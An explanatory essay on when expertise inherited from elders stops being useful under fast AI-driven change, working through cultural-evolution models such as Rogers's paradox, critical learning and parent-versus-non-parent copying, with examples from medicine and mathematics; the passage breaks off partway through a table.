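# When inherited human expertise stops being useful under fast AI-driven change

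## How people inherit expertise and three ways it can lose its use

Inherited expertise is the skill and judgement that people acquire from an earlier generation of parents, teachers and senior colleagues. Some of it takes the form of advice. New doctoral students used to ask Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, how they could compete with Richard Karp or Avi Wigderson, two of the most eminent researchers in the field. Fortnow would reply that Karp and Wigderson have limited time, so a student can work on problems they leave alone or think about one problem for longer than they can. In the August 2026 blog post *Centaur Math*, Fortnow wrote that students now ask the same question about Claude and ChatGPT, and that the old answer is hard to give. Fortnow's new, more general advice is to do mathematics if you love it, use AI to go further, and stay agile.

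The old advice was sound when Fortnow first gave it, because the strongest rivals were few and busy. That changed within one career. When AI speeds up changes like this, some of what older people know may no longer be worth learning. Other knowledge may still be worth learning but have no one left to teach it, which matters even more if people need that knowledge to judge the AI.

### Learning for oneself and learning from others

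Researchers who study cultural evolution, the spread and change of knowledge and habits in a population, distinguish two ways of acquiring a skill. Individual learning means finding out what works through one's own trial, observation or reasoning, which takes effort and can be risky. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* (Deffner and McElreath, 2022) presents a mathematical model of populations with old and young members, in which juveniles who experiment are less likely to survive to adulthood and have only a chance of finding behaviour that works. Social learning means acquiring behaviour or knowledge from others. It is usually easier and safer because someone else has already made the discovery, but the person being learned from may have learned in conditions that no longer hold.

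Social learning has three routes, which Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman modelled in 1981 and which Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 6* sets out in simplified form. Vertical transmission is learning from one's parents, oblique transmission is learning from other members of their generation, and horizontal transmission is learning from members of one's own. A workplace mentor is therefore an oblique source, although people often use "vertical" for anything learned from someone senior, including what a senior partner teaches a trainee. The distinction matters in practice because people can't choose their parents, whereas a trainee can change firms and a firm can stop paying for mentoring. Real generations also overlap, as Mesoudi points out, so a colleague five years ahead is partly an oblique source and partly a horizontal one.

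*The life history of learning* reports that children in many societies learn first from their parents and later from peers or other adults. The mix varies a good deal between peoples. For *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge*, Bira, Hewlett and Hagen (2026) followed 59 children aged 3 to 18 in southern Ethiopia for two hours each. Children of the Nyangatom, herders who rank people by generation, learned more from parents and other adults. Children of the Koygu, who think of themselves as hunters and treat one another as equals, learned more from other children. But in earlier work described in *The life history of learning*, the children of Aka hunter-gatherers in central Africa learned mostly from their parents, while the children of neighbouring farmers turned early to peers and other adults. So how a people makes its living does not determine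 whom its children learn from. Bira and colleagues attribute the Nyangatom pattern to respect for age and the Koygu pattern to crowded villages with many siblings, though a comparison of two communities cannot separate those causes.

### How fast expertise dates

Humans inherit both genes and culture, and each affects the other. Gene-culture coevolution is the joint evolution of inherited learning tendencies and the knowledge people acquire through them, though researchers also use the term for other feedback between genes and culture. The standard example is milk, which *Not by Selection Alone* (Kasser, Lala and colleagues, 2025) covers in detail. Cattle-keeping gave some populations a new food, which favoured gene variants that let adults digest lactose, and the spread of those variants may have made dairying more worthwhile. However, selection for the variants does not seem to track how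 much milk people used, and some populations may have adapted by making yoghurt, which contains less lactose. For expertise, the important feedback involves learning itself, because genetic evolution also shapes the psychology with which people copy one another (*A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning*). Genes usually change slowly, so people may carry a readiness to trust their elders that evolved when much less changed in a lifetime, though the milk example does not test this.

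The models represent the pace of change with a single number, u, which is the chance per period that the environment changes so that previously successful behaviour stops working. If that chance is the same every year, a lesson learned t years ago still holds with probability (1 − u)^t. At a u of 1 per cent a year, a lesson from thirty years ago has a 74 per cent chance of still holding. At 10 per cent, it has a 4 per cent chance. This is why copying becomes less useful in the models as change speeds up.

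Estimating u is hard, as figures from medicine show. *STORIES statement*, a set of standards for research on medical education, reports a half-life of 45 years for clinical truth in surgery, or a u of about 1.5 per cent a year. *Spontaneously retrievable knowledge of German general practitioners depending on time since graduation* cites a half-life of five to ten years for medical knowledge in general, or a u of roughly 7 to 13 per cent a year. At the end of a thirty-year career, a doctor could still rely on more than 60 per cent of what medical school taught by the first estimate, but at most 13 per cent by the second. The two estimates probably measure different things. It is easy to mistake growth in a literature for the overturning of what it contains. *The augmented physician* gives estimates that the medical literature doubled about every 50 years in 1950 and every 3.5 years by 2010,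 while the core frameworks for hypertension, diabetes or acute chest pain stayed stable over long periods of practice.

A single value of u for a whole profession also hides the fact that parts of its expertise go out of date at different speeds. A surgeon's knowledge of anatomy hardly dates at all. Views on when to operate go out of date when a better technique arrives, and skill with a particular machine's software and controls goes out of date when the hospital buys a different one. *Impact of robotic platform transition on short term outcomes* describes a hospital where colorectal surgeons moved from one surgical robot to another. They spent longer at the console after the change, but most outcomes for patients after the operation did not change significantly. This suggests that the surgeons' knowledge of the body and the operation carried over, while their skill in handling the machine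 did not. However, this was one institution's experience, and operating time also depends on the whole team and on which instruments are available.

### Margaret Mead's three kinds of society

Before these models existed, the anthropologist Margaret Mead linked the authority of elders to the pace of change. In *Culture and commitment* (1970), she sorted cultures by whom their members learn from.

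In a culture that Mead called postfigurative, children learn mainly from their forebears. In her opening chapter, Mead explains that change is so slow that grandparents cannot imagine a newborn grandchild's future differing from their own past. In a cofigurative culture, which arises after a break with the past, children and adults alike learn from their peers. The Spectator's review *Immigrants in time* (1970) lists the breaks Mead proposed: a catastrophe that kills the old, a new technology to which their knowledge is irrelevant, or, most typically, migration to a place where their ways do not apply. In a prefigurative culture, adults also learn from their children. Mead thought the whole world was becoming prefigurative around 1970. She saw everyone who had grown up before the Second World War as an immigrant in time. The young could now tell their elders, "You have never been young in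 the world I am young in", a line quoted in *A Study of the Generation Gap*, a review in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*. Mead therefore thought adults should teach children how to learn and leave open what they learn.

Mead drew this scheme from observation and illustrated it richly, but did not test it. She conceded that people had overextended the model of primitive society behind it, and the reviewer in *The Press* recalled that critics had found faulty logic in some of her studies. The link between slow change and the standing of elders has lasted better. Deffner and McElreath take it as their starting point, citing ancient Sparta and the Samburu herders of Kenya as societies that defer to age. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* also associates learning from parents with stable environments.

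Mead's confidence in the young as teachers seems less justified for AI. In the summer of 2023, a team that included Katherine Kellogg of MIT interviewed 78 consultants with one or two years' experience who had just used the AI model GPT-4 on a business problem. The team asked what difficulties the model might cause with their managers. MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues* reports that the juniors mostly proposed changes to human routines, such as training users to check the output. Specialists would rather change the system, for instance by choosing a model that links to its sources. The team concluded that seniors should not rely on juniors to teach them about generative AI. This is early evidence, and nobody observed whether the managers learned better from anyone else. But there is reason to expect the result, because unlike Mead's young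 people, who had grown up in the new world, these consultants had first encountered GPT-4 at about the same time as their bosses.

Peers are no better placed when tools change within months. In *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), a doctoral student advised others not to worry too much, but added that this answer held for March 2026 and might already be out of date for later readers. Elders can relearn, a possibility that Deffner and McElreath leave out of their main equations, and then pass on new content through oblique transmission. Two months after the student's post, for example, Etingof, a professor at MIT, advised students to make the most of AI in order to know more mathematics, in a beginners' guide called *Use of AI in mathematical research* (2026).

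### Outdated, replaced and lost expertise

When people call someone's knowledge obsolete they may mean any of three things, and the difference decides what to do about it.

Outdated expertise is knowledge that was right when learned but is now wrong. Eye surgeons once learned to wait until a cataract was "ripe" before removing it. *Medicine*, an essay on whether medicine is a science or an art, gives this rule as its example of a dead idea. Surgeons now operate when the cataract causes symptoms, dissolve the lens with ultrasound and replace it with a synthetic one. If a mentor still taught the old rule, patients would be left with poor sight for no reason.

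Replaced expertise is still right, but AI supplies it with less time and effort. *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) describes a clear case from the spring of 2026, when Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, gave the program a question from a paper by the mathematician Mel Nathanson. The question concerns a set of k whole numbers and all the sums of two of them, including each number added to itself. The count of different sums can be anything from 2k − 1 to k(k + 1)/2. Nathanson had shown how to reach every count in that range with numbers no larger than 2^k − 1, and Gowers asked whether smaller numbers would do. In 17 minutes the program found a construction whose largest number grows only as the square of k, which is the best possible. In less than an hour, it then improved on a harder result by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, with an idea that Rajagopal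 would have been "very proud" to reach after a week or two. Everything Nathanson and Rajagopal knew is still true, and a beginner who learns their methods learns nothing false.

Lost expertise is knowledge that is still needed but that too few people have learned or kept in practice. In *Is AI Creating Incompetent Experts?*, Ravindran compares AI tools that take over the tasks through which professionals used to learn with overfishing off Norway. The overfishing removed the experienced herring, and the young fish, with none to follow, took new routes into colder, inhospitable water. The analogy shows that knowledge can stop being passed on within one generation, but it leaves open whether this has happened in any profession. People can also lose skills they once had. *Surgery and technical skill decay*, a review of the research, reports a measurable decline in keyhole-surgery skills after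 as little as 11 weeks. That finding came from medical students, however, and experienced surgeons may keep their skills for longer.

The remedy for outdated expertise is to stop teaching it. More mentoring does harm because it passes the error to another generation, and money is better spent on finding out early that a rule has failed. Where AI has replaced a skill, people may be right to stop learning it if nothing else depended on the learning, but often something did. Supervisors used to start doctoral students on a gentle problem, and Gowers observes that this is no longer an option if AI can solve the gentle ones, although students can work with AI too, and fields less centred on problems than combinatorics may fare differently. In finance, AI gives young advisers analytical reach that once took a decade to build, but routine junior work is disappearing. The technology executives interviewed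 in *Young advisors’ AI edge hinges on mentorship, not more data* (Greenberg, 2026) therefore want firms to teach client judgement alongside AI. In both cases the remedy is to find another way to teach what people used to learn from the routine task.

Preventing the loss of expertise takes practice alongside skilled people, so the spending has to begin while those people are still working. It is a serious mistake to treat replaced expertise as outdated. If a firm drops a skill because AI supplies it, then discovers ten years later that it needs people who can catch the AI's errors, its own decision has turned replaced expertise into lost expertise. Professions can also make the opposite mistake by defending everything their elders know, including outdated practices such as waiting for cataracts to ripen before operating.

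### Tacit knowledge and the ability to check AI

How hard it is to recover lost expertise depends largely on how much of it is tacit, meaning that it is hard to write down and people learn it through practice and contact with skilled people. The Ethiopian study helps show how tacit knowledge differs from knowledge that is merely hard to see. Bira and colleagues called knowledge opaque if watching an action does not reveal its purpose, as with marriage norms, and complex if it involves many visible steps, as with making a bow. Teaching, which included storytelling and commands, was 15 percentage points more likely than other kinds of learning to concern something opaque, and 8 points less likely to concern a complex skill. An elder can tell a child whom she may marry, but three of the five adults interviewed called elaborate hair braiding difficult, and the researchers saw a Koygu girl of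 about four learning it by practising on her mother. Tacit knowledge is more like hair braiding than marriage norms, and a written record preserves it badly.

Oversight capacity is people's ability to understand, judge and correct what AI systems do, and it draws on tacit knowledge of this kind. Gowers could check the program's first proof himself, given some time. The later proof extended Rajagopal's work, and Gowers could not have followed it without reading Rajagopal's paper carefully, so he sent it to Nathanson, who forwarded it to Rajagopal. Rajagopal judged the final version almost certainly correct, both line by line and in its ideas. He was still a student, but he could judge the proof because he had spent the previous summer building such sets himself. Mathematics has some protection because a proof assistant, a program that verifies a formal proof step by step, can do part of the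 checking. Gowers suggests using one to vet results that AI produces, but no equivalent exists for checking a financial adviser's judgement of a client.

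## Models of when copying the previous generation pays

First-hand experience like Rajagopal's is hard to acquire. Many mathematical models of when copying others is better than learning first-hand build on one that Alan Rogers, an anthropologist at the University of Utah, published in 1988.

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, used an imaginary animal called the snerdwump to test an argument then common among people who studied human evolution. The argument was that culture must on average help people leave more descendants, because natural selection produced the human capacity for it. Some snerdwumps learn individually, as rats do when they try an unfamiliar food and wait to see whether it makes them ill. Others copy a member of the previous generation.

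### Rogers's model and its equilibrium

In a simplified version of the model, correct behaviour is worth 1 and wrong behaviour is worth 0. Individual learning always succeeds but subtracts c, leaving the learner with 1 − c. Copying subtracts nothing. The world changes with probability u in each generation. A copier imitates a randomly chosen member of the previous generation, and is wrong if that individual was wrong or if the world has changed since. Rogers's own version allows a deduction for copying too, and has the same equilibrium when that deduction is zero.

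Suppose that a share p of the population copies, and let q be the average share whose behaviour is correct. Individual learners are always correct. A copier is correct with probability (1 − u)q, because the copied individual must have been right and the world must have stayed the same. Therefore:

q = (1 − p) + p(1 − u)q, which rearranges to q = (1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − u))

While copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy is an individual learner, so q is close to 1 and a copier earns about 1 − u. That is more than 1 − c whenever u is smaller than c, and copying spreads. As it spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose information is older, and their payoff falls. The spread stops when both kinds of learner earn the same, at (1 − u)q = 1 − c. Putting in the expression for q gives the share of copiers at equilibrium:

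p = (c − u) / (c(1 − u))

This share falls to zero when u reaches c. The table gives the share for c = 0.2, where finding the answer without copying uses up a fifth of the answer's value.

| Chance of change per generation (u) | Share who copy | Share behaving correctly | Average spending on individual learning | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 92% | 82% | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 56% | 89% | 0.09 | 0.80 |
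| 0.20 | 0% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

As the world changes faster, the share of the population that copies falls from nine in ten to none, but the mean payoff stays at 0.8. Individual learners earn 0.8 whatever anyone else does, and copiers earn the same at equilibrium. With faster change, more people learn for themselves and are right more often, but the payoff they lose by learning cancels the gain. As long as the world changes at all, the mean payoff depends only on c, the payoff lost to individual learning, so halving c would raise the mean to 0.9 at any speed of change.

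Rogers also calculated how rarely the environment must change if a population that learns mostly by copying is to keep up with it. If 90 per cent of learning is copying, a correlation of 0.9 between behaviour and environment requires that the environment change only about once in 162 generations, or nearly 4,700 years for humans.

### Why researchers call the result a paradox

In Rogers's model, copying spreads because it benefits the copier, but once it has spread, nobody is better off than if everyone had learned alone. Researchers call this Rogers's paradox because it seems to conflict with the usual explanation of human success, that people learn from one another. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, point out that the mathematics contains no contradiction. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025), which also adds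 an AI system to the model, attributes the result to a conflict of incentives. Each individual learner does better by switching to copying, but how well copiers do depends on how many individual learners remain. Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 18* compares copiers to birds that follow others to food, which eat well while many others are searching but find no new food themselves.

The result holds even when individual learning sometimes fails. Mesoudi simulated 10,000 individuals who found the correct behaviour only half the time when they learned alone. With c = 0.2 and u = 0.1, about 80 per cent ended up copying, and the population still did no better on average than individual learners.

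Copying can even leave a population worse off. Rendell and colleagues simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid where offspring settled beside their parents and copiers imitated their neighbours. Copying often took over almost completely, although the average payoff fell below what individual learners would have received. Copiers beside an individual learner did better than the individual learners, and much better than copiers surrounded by other copiers, so clusters of copiers kept growing at their edges. When survival also depended on payoff, some populations died out. When offspring instead scattered across the whole grid, the population behaved much as Rogers had predicted. Copying raised the average payoff when the environment had only ten possible states and learning individually greatly reduced the learner's payoff.

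### Learners who check what they copy

Rogers's snerdwumps find out whether a copied behaviour works only when it is too late to change it. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) added a critical learner, who copies first, checks the result, and learns individually if the copied behaviour fails.

In the simplified model, a population of critical learners always ends up with the correct behaviour. Copying succeeds with probability 1 − u and gives a payoff of 1. With probability u it fails, and finding the new answer reduces the payoff by c. The mean payoff is therefore 1 − cu. When c is 0.2, that is 0.996 at u = 0.02, 0.98 at u = 0.1 and 0.96 at u = 0.2, against 0.8 for individual learners in every case. At u = 0.2 no pure copiers survive, but critical learners still copy successfully four times in five. So when u reaches c, accepting elders' knowledge unchecked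 is no longer worthwhile, but that knowledge is still worth trying first.

Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning always beats pure copying and usually beats individual learning. Once common, it can persist against the other strategies unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or copying is much more burdensome than individual learning.

The figures above also assume that the check never misses a failure. Suppose instead that it catches a wrong copy with probability d. The mean payoff of a population of critical learners then becomes:

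d(1 − cu) / (u + (1 − u)d)

When c is 0.2 and u is 0.1, learners who catch every failure get a payoff of 0.98, and those who catch half get 0.89. Those who catch only a fifth get 0.70, which is less than they would get by learning alone. Weak checking lowers the payoff this much because the next generation copies the errors that learners miss. In this model, the share of failures caught, d, is a crude measure of oversight capacity, and critical learning beats learning alone only if d is high enough.

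Real skills are seldom simply right or wrong, so a critical learner also needs a standard for what is good enough. Ehn and Laland (2012), in *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning*, modelled skills that people can keep refining. Their example is an axe, which can be a bare rock, a sharpened rock, or a sharpened rock with a drilled hole and a handle. Each refinement makes the axe more useful and harder to copy. If critical learners accept the crudest version, their average payoff falls as they become common, and they do not escape the paradox. In one worked case, each learner did best by accepting any solution with at least three levels of refinement, but the group did best with a standard of six. Refining a solution beyond three levels lowered the individual's own payoff but benefited everyone who later copied that individual.

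That gap between the private and the shared benefit matters for training, because a junior who stops learning once the work is good enough for today may be acting sensibly but will have less to pass on as a senior. Ehn and Laland also modelled learners who copy first and then always try to improve on the copy. These learners built up more skill over the generations than any other type, although critical learners did better when each further refinement was worth less than the one before.

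### Long calm periods and sudden change

In Rogers's model, every copier is wrong in the generation when the world changes, which the averages do not show. At a u of 0.1, the 44 per cent of the population who are individual learners still behave correctly, and the share behaving correctly rises to 69 per cent a generation later. At a u of 0.02, only 8 per cent behave correctly in the generation of the change, and it takes another eight generations for more than half to do so, assuming the mix of learners stays the same and no further change comes. When the world changes less often, failures are therefore rarer, but each one affects more of the population and lasts longer.

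In Rogers's model, the environment has the same chance of changing in every generation, but many real environments vary a little from year to year and a lot over centuries. Ecologists call such variation noise and name its patterns by colour. White noise has equally large variation over short and long periods, while red noise has larger variation over long periods.

Hal Whitehead, a biologist at Dalhousie University, simulated competition among 15 strategies to test how the pattern of environmental variation affects learning (*Learning, climate and the evolution of cultural capacity*, 2007). Some individuals inherited fixed behaviour through their genes, some learned alone, some copied parents or others, and some combined these methods according to circumstances. Fixed behaviour persisted when the environment had little effect on survival. Individual learning did best under large white-noise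 variation, where last year's conditions don't help predict this year's. Copying did better under red noise, where larger changes unfold over longer periods. Whitehead concluded that temperature variation is usually not red enough to make copying worthwhile, but that variation in the numbers of many prey species is, especially at sea. This might help explain why both humans and whales rely heavily on culture.

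*The evolution of conformist social learning can cause population collapse* (Whitehead and Richerson, 2009) describes an evolutionary simulation with red noise, in which most of the variation comes as rare, large shifts. During the long calm periods between them, the disadvantages of individual learning outweigh its benefits, and it can disappear from the population. Behaviour then stops following the environment, but nothing seems wrong until the next large shift, when payoffs fall and the population may shrink or die out. Richerson told *Nature*'s news service that the mix of learners that evolves in quiet times has "too little individual learning to cope with rarer big changes" (Jones, 2009, *Conformists may kill civilizations*).

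Copying was less likely to take over completely when individual learning carried little penalty, when the population was large, or when the environment was more variable or less dominated by slow changes. It was also less likely to take over when individuals copied their parents instead of the general population, or did not simply follow the majority. Once copying had taken over, collapse was likely unless individuals preferred to copy those who were doing well. In this model, frequent disruption is safer than a long calm because it keeps individual learners in the population.

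Whitehead and Richerson suggest that their model fits some historical collapses. Jones gives the examples of the Maya of southern Mexico in the eighth and ninth centuries and the Norse settlers in Greenland, who kept to Scandinavian ways as conditions grew harsher and did not adopt the more effective practices of the Inuit. The Norse case fits the model better because people with a better method lived nearby. But both examples were chosen to fit a finished model, and ecological change might have ruined the Maya even if they had learned differently. Luke Rendell, who also found collapses in the grid simulations, told Jones that the idea was plausible but that researchers lacked the data on human behaviour to test it.

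If the mechanism carries over to working life, it would affect professions whose methods have worked well for decades. Such a profession has good reason to train people in the established method and little reason to pay for experiments. It would look efficient while the method worked, but few of its members could devise another when it failed.

### Learners who mix strategies and notice change

An obvious objection to these models is that real people mix copying with individual learning and notice when the world has changed. Rogers anticipated part of this objection by listing what the model leaves out, including any tendency to copy successful people, any improvement of copied behaviour, and any choice of learning method based on the quality of the information available.

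Mixing copying with working things out does not by itself raise the mean payoff. If everyone copies a random 56 per cent of their skills and works out the rest, with c = 0.2 and u = 0.1, the algebra is the same as before and the mean payoff is still 0.8. People gain only if they can tell which skills to copy and which to work out, as critical learners do by checking.

Noticing change does escape the paradox, but it usually has a cost. Ehn and Laland assume that checking is free, while noting that earlier models gave it a cost. Suppose that a reliable check costs k and that everyone is a critical learner, with a payoff of 1 − k − cu. Someone who copies without checking gets 1 − u, because everyone else's behaviour was right before any change, and so does better whenever k is greater than u(1 − c). If c is 0.2, that threshold is 0.08 when u is 0.1, but only 0.016 when u is 0.02. At the slower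 rate of change, people will abandon even a check that costs a tenth as much as finding the answer alone. Very fast change also makes checking less worthwhile, because copies fail so often that learners may as well start from scratch. When u is 0.5, a check has to cost less than 0.1 to be worth making.

The objection therefore does not refute Whitehead and Richerson's result. In their model, a population collapses when it has neither individual learners nor the mentally demanding habits that would lead it to better behaviour. People who notice change are well protected, but during a long stable period they do better if they stop looking for it.

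A more damaging part of the objection is that most people know several ways of doing a job, whereas Rogers's snerdwumps have one behaviour at a time. Kandler and Laland (2013), in *Tradeoffs between the strength of conformity and number of conformists*, review models with conflicting results on copying under rapid change. In most of them, copying evolves less easily when change is more likely. But a computer tournament between learning strategies suggested that copying could beat individual learning even when the environment changed fast. Kandler and Laland attribute the difference partly to the number of behaviours each competitor could hold. A learner that has copied several behaviours can switch to another when the environment changes.

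Kandler and Laland's own simulations lead to a similar conclusion. They gave a population 15 ways of meeting one need, each suited to different conditions, and looked for the mix of learning that served the population best. Even under rapid change, that mix included a good deal of copying, along with more individual learning and a greater variety of behaviours. Because they fixed the learning strategies in advance, their results show which mix would be best for the population but not whether people would adopt it.

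A stock of old methods helps more if old answers can become right again. Enquist and colleagues assumed they never do. This is realistic for a technique that a better one has replaced, such as waiting for cataracts to ripen. It is less realistic for navigation without satellites, which would become useful again whenever the satellite signal failed.

### Applying the models to a profession

The models are most useful for comparing one kind of knowledge with another. Rogers compared knowing what to eat with knowing how to hunt. The foods available to the Aché, foragers in eastern Paraguay, may change so quickly that tradition is a poor guide to what to eat, and other researchers had found that Aché choices fitted a simple model of efficient foraging. Hunting techniques probably change slowly and are hard to discover alone, so Rogers expected people to copy them even where they fitted local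 conditions poorly. He advised some scepticism about these conclusions because the model is so simple. By the same reasoning, office staff would work out a new software tool for themselves but learn from senior colleagues how to handle a difficult client.

The models use u as an input, and none of them supplies its value for surgery, accounting or programming. They are also hard to test against real populations because, as Kandler and Laland note, researchers often cannot directly observe how people learned what they know. Researchers instead try to infer this from which behaviours become more or less common.

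Even with a good estimate for a profession, u would depend on the gap in years between teacher and learner. With the 45-year half-life for surgery, a lesson has a 37 per cent chance of having failed after thirty years and a 7 per cent chance after five. Unchecked copying is worthwhile only when u is below c, so copying a surgeon thirty years older makes sense if working the matter out alone would use up more than 37 per cent of the knowledge's value. For a surgeon five years older, the threshold is 7 per cent.

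Nobody has measured c in these units either, but it clearly varies a great deal. A surgeon who learned by trial and error would injure patients, so trainees have reason to copy even when much of what they copy will become outdated. A programmer can often test an idea in an afternoon and lose almost nothing if it fails, so has far less reason to copy an older colleague.

Rogers's model also covers only one way knowledge can fail. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026), a study of AI models trained on one another's output, contrasts it with a 2004 model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. In Rogers's model, people copy faithfully but the world changes, which produces outdated expertise. In Henrich's, the world stays the same, but most copies are slightly worse than the original, and a shrinking population has too few learners to make up the difference. This is closer to lost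 expertise. Rogers's individual learners can always recover the correct behaviour by learning it for themselves, however long everyone else has been copying. Once people have lost tacit knowledge, there may be nobody who can recover it alone, however much effort they put in.

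## Models of whom to copy and what to copy

Copiers in Rogers's model imitate a random member of the previous generation. Real learners can choose between a parent, a neighbour, a veteran and someone only slightly older, and they can copy what that person does or learn why it works. Researchers have since modelled these choices. The best choice depends on how fast the world changes and what happens to people who get things wrong.

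### What a child's existence reveals about its parents

*When Natural Selection Favors Imitation of Parents* (McElreath and Strimling, 2008) extends Rogers's model by splitting copiers into those who copy one of their two parents and those who copy a random adult. Other individuals still learn alone. Children inherit their way of learning genetically. The world changes with probability u, after children are born but before they learn.

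In one version of the model, correct behaviour multiplies a person's fertility by a factor b > 1. Couples who behave correctly have more children, so a randomly chosen child is more likely to have such parents. This gives children a reason to copy their parents even if they know nothing else about them.

McElreath and Strimling illustrate this with three couples. The first couple both behave correctly and have four children, the second are mixed and have three, and the third both behave wrongly and have two. Children who copy a parent at random are always right in the first family, right half the time in the second, and never right in the third. Across all nine children, the chance of being right is (4 + 1.5 + 0)/9, or 0.611. Children who copy an adult from outside the family have only a 4/9 chance of being right, or 0.444.

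Part of that gap arises because the example is so small. When children in the family of four copy a non-parent, only one of the four adults available behaves correctly, because their own parents are two of the three who do. In a large population, copying a non-parent would succeed half the time. The gap between 0.611 and 0.5 would remain, and it compounds over the generations as successful lineages grow.

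Just after the world changes, non-parents are better to copy than parents. Only individual learners have the right behaviour at that point, and many of their children are individual learners too, so they don't need to copy. The children who do copy come mostly from families of copiers, whose behaviour is out of date, so they are more likely to find an individual learner outside the family. In McElreath and Strimling's example, where a single individual learner has found the new behaviour, children who copy a parent succeed one time in ten, and those who copy a non-parent succeed two times in ten. If the world then stays the same, the new behaviour spreads through families, and parents become as good a source as non-parents. If it soon changes again, children who copy their parents do worse on average.

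How stable the world must be depends on the burden of learning alone. In McElreath and Strimling's model, c is the share of fitness an individual learner keeps, whereas in the simplified version of Rogers's model it was the amount lost. Learning from parents takes over completely when u, the chance that the world changes in a generation, is below 1 − c. If c is 0.93, as in a simulation they plot, the world must change in fewer than 7 per cent of generations, which for humans means less than about once in 400 years. Few modern occupations are that stable, although the threshold is higher for skills that are very hard to learn alone.

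When learning from parents takes over, the population escapes Rogers's paradox. Individual learners multiply briefly after each change, find the new correct behaviour, and then dwindle, so the population gets their discoveries without constantly bearing the burden of individual learning. If b is 1.1, c is 0.93 and u is 0.05, average fertility is 1.045 times the baseline, compared with 1.023 if everyone learned alone. Critical learning also lets a population escape the paradox, so learning from parents is not essential. McElreath and Strimling's simulations showed that the equations overstate the range of conditions that favour learning from parents, especially when correct behaviour matters a great deal.

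The advantage of copying parents disappears when correct behaviour helps people survive to adulthood but doesn't affect how many children they have. All families are then the same size, and every adult available to copy has survived, so parents are no more likely than other adults to behave correctly. Learning from parents can then spread only if parents are easier to copy, perhaps because they are nearby or more willing to teach. McElreath and Strimling therefore expect mothers to learn child care from their own mothers, but don't expect people to favour their parents when learning to forage.

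Professional skill rarely determines how many children people have, so this argument gives little reason to prefer a parent's career advice. It may apply better to mentors. If senior partners whose methods succeed take on more trainees, then a mentor's having many trainees is some evidence that the mentor's methods work. The same drawback applies, because the firms with the most trainees may be those that did best before the latest change.

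Field evidence does not settle how closely people follow this logic. Children often behave like their parents, but McElreath and Strimling point out that shared genes, or learning from other adults who behave like the parents, can also produce this resemblance. Aunger's study of food taboos in the Ituri Forest of central Africa, which they regard as one of the best, suggested that people first acquired taboos from their parents, but that later learning from other adults had a huge effect on which taboos they held.

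### When old answers become right again

McElreath and Strimling assume that an old answer never becomes right again. Ram, Liberman and Feldman (2018), in *Evolution of vertical and oblique transmission under fluctuating selection*, studied an environment that switches back and forth between favouring one behaviour and another. Each child in their model copies a parent with probability ρ and otherwise copies a random adult, and nobody learns alone.

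The same researchers set out the equation again in a follow-up, *Vertical and oblique cultural transmission fluctuating in time and in space* (2019). Suppose that a share x of adults practise behaviour A, which currently gives them b times as many children as other people. The share who practise A in the next generation is:

x′ = ρbx / (1 + (b − 1)x) + (1 − ρ)x

The second term covers children who copy random adults. They reproduce the existing mix of behaviour exactly, so only children who copy their parents move the population towards whatever behaviour led people to have more children.

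If half of the adults practise A and b is 1.1, then 52.4 per cent of the children who copy parents acquire A, against 50 per cent of those who copy random adults. Parents are slightly better guides if A keeps working. If the environment switches before the children grow up, parents are slightly worse, because only 47.6 per cent of the children who copy them acquire the behaviour that now works. When each phase lasts many generations, parents are usually the better source. When the environment switches every generation, parents are always more likely than random adults to practise the behaviour that is about to fail.

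Ram and colleagues found that very rapid change tends to favour copying non-parents, though the outcome depends on both the length of the cycle and the strength of selection. They also found that the rate of copying parents that evolves can differ markedly from the rate that maximises the population's long-run growth. So a widespread habit of trusting one's own elders, or of ignoring them, may not serve everyone best.

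Sano and Takezawa (2025) tested how much the result depends on having only two behaviours and a regular cycle. They simulated 1,000 individuals for 5,000 generations, with random environmental changes and either two or five possible behaviours. The tendency to copy non-parents rose clearly above one-half, to 71 per cent, only when there were two behaviours, the correct one doubled fitness, and the environment had a 50 per cent chance of changing each generation. With five behaviours, a change makes only one of the four wrong behaviours correct, so most adults who were wrong before the change are still wrong after it, and a random adult is a poor model to copy.

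This conflicts with McElreath and Strimling, who found that learning from non-parents could evolve with a 30 per cent chance of change per generation. Sano and Takezawa suggest that the difference comes from individual learners, which their simulations leave out, although the models differ in other ways too. If that is right, looking beyond one's mentor after a disruption helps only if somebody elsewhere is working out what to do, because when a whole profession is waiting for others to find the answer, additional advisers will only repeat the old one.

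McElreath and Strimling point out that learning from non-parents also allows beliefs to spread because they attract copiers, even if they harm the people who hold them. Their example is becoming a scientist, which may leave people with fewer children but gives them a wider audience. In Sano and Takezawa's simulations of a stable environment, harmful behaviour stayed at or below 20 per cent when children were no more likely to copy it than other behaviour, but reached 89 per cent in some conditions when they were twice as likely to copy it.

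### When older people know better

Reaching old age shows that a person has survived, just as having a child shows that a person is fertile. Deffner and McElreath worked out when this makes older people better to copy. In their model, people learn once, as juveniles, and the world then changes with probability u in each period of their adult lives. These changes make older people's knowledge wrong. But if people who behave wrongly tend to die sooner, those who reach old age are more likely to have been right, an effect Deffner and McElreath call demographic filtering.

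To see how the two effects combine, consider a group of people of the same age, of whom a share q behave correctly. Let s be the survival rate of those who are wrong divided by the survival rate of those who are right. One period later, the average share of survivors who behave correctly is:

(1 − u)q / (q + s(1 − q))

The share has risen if this is greater than q, which rearranges to:

q < 1 − u/(1 − s)

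In Deffner and McElreath's model of a slowly growing population, older people are better adapted than younger ones only if the chance that a juvenile learns the right behaviour is below 1 − u/(1 − s). The table gives this threshold for several values of s and u. Where the threshold is zero, older people are never better adapted.

| Relative survival of those who are wrong (s) | Threshold at u = 0.01 | Threshold at u = 0.05 | Threshold at u = 0.10 |
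|---|---|---|---|
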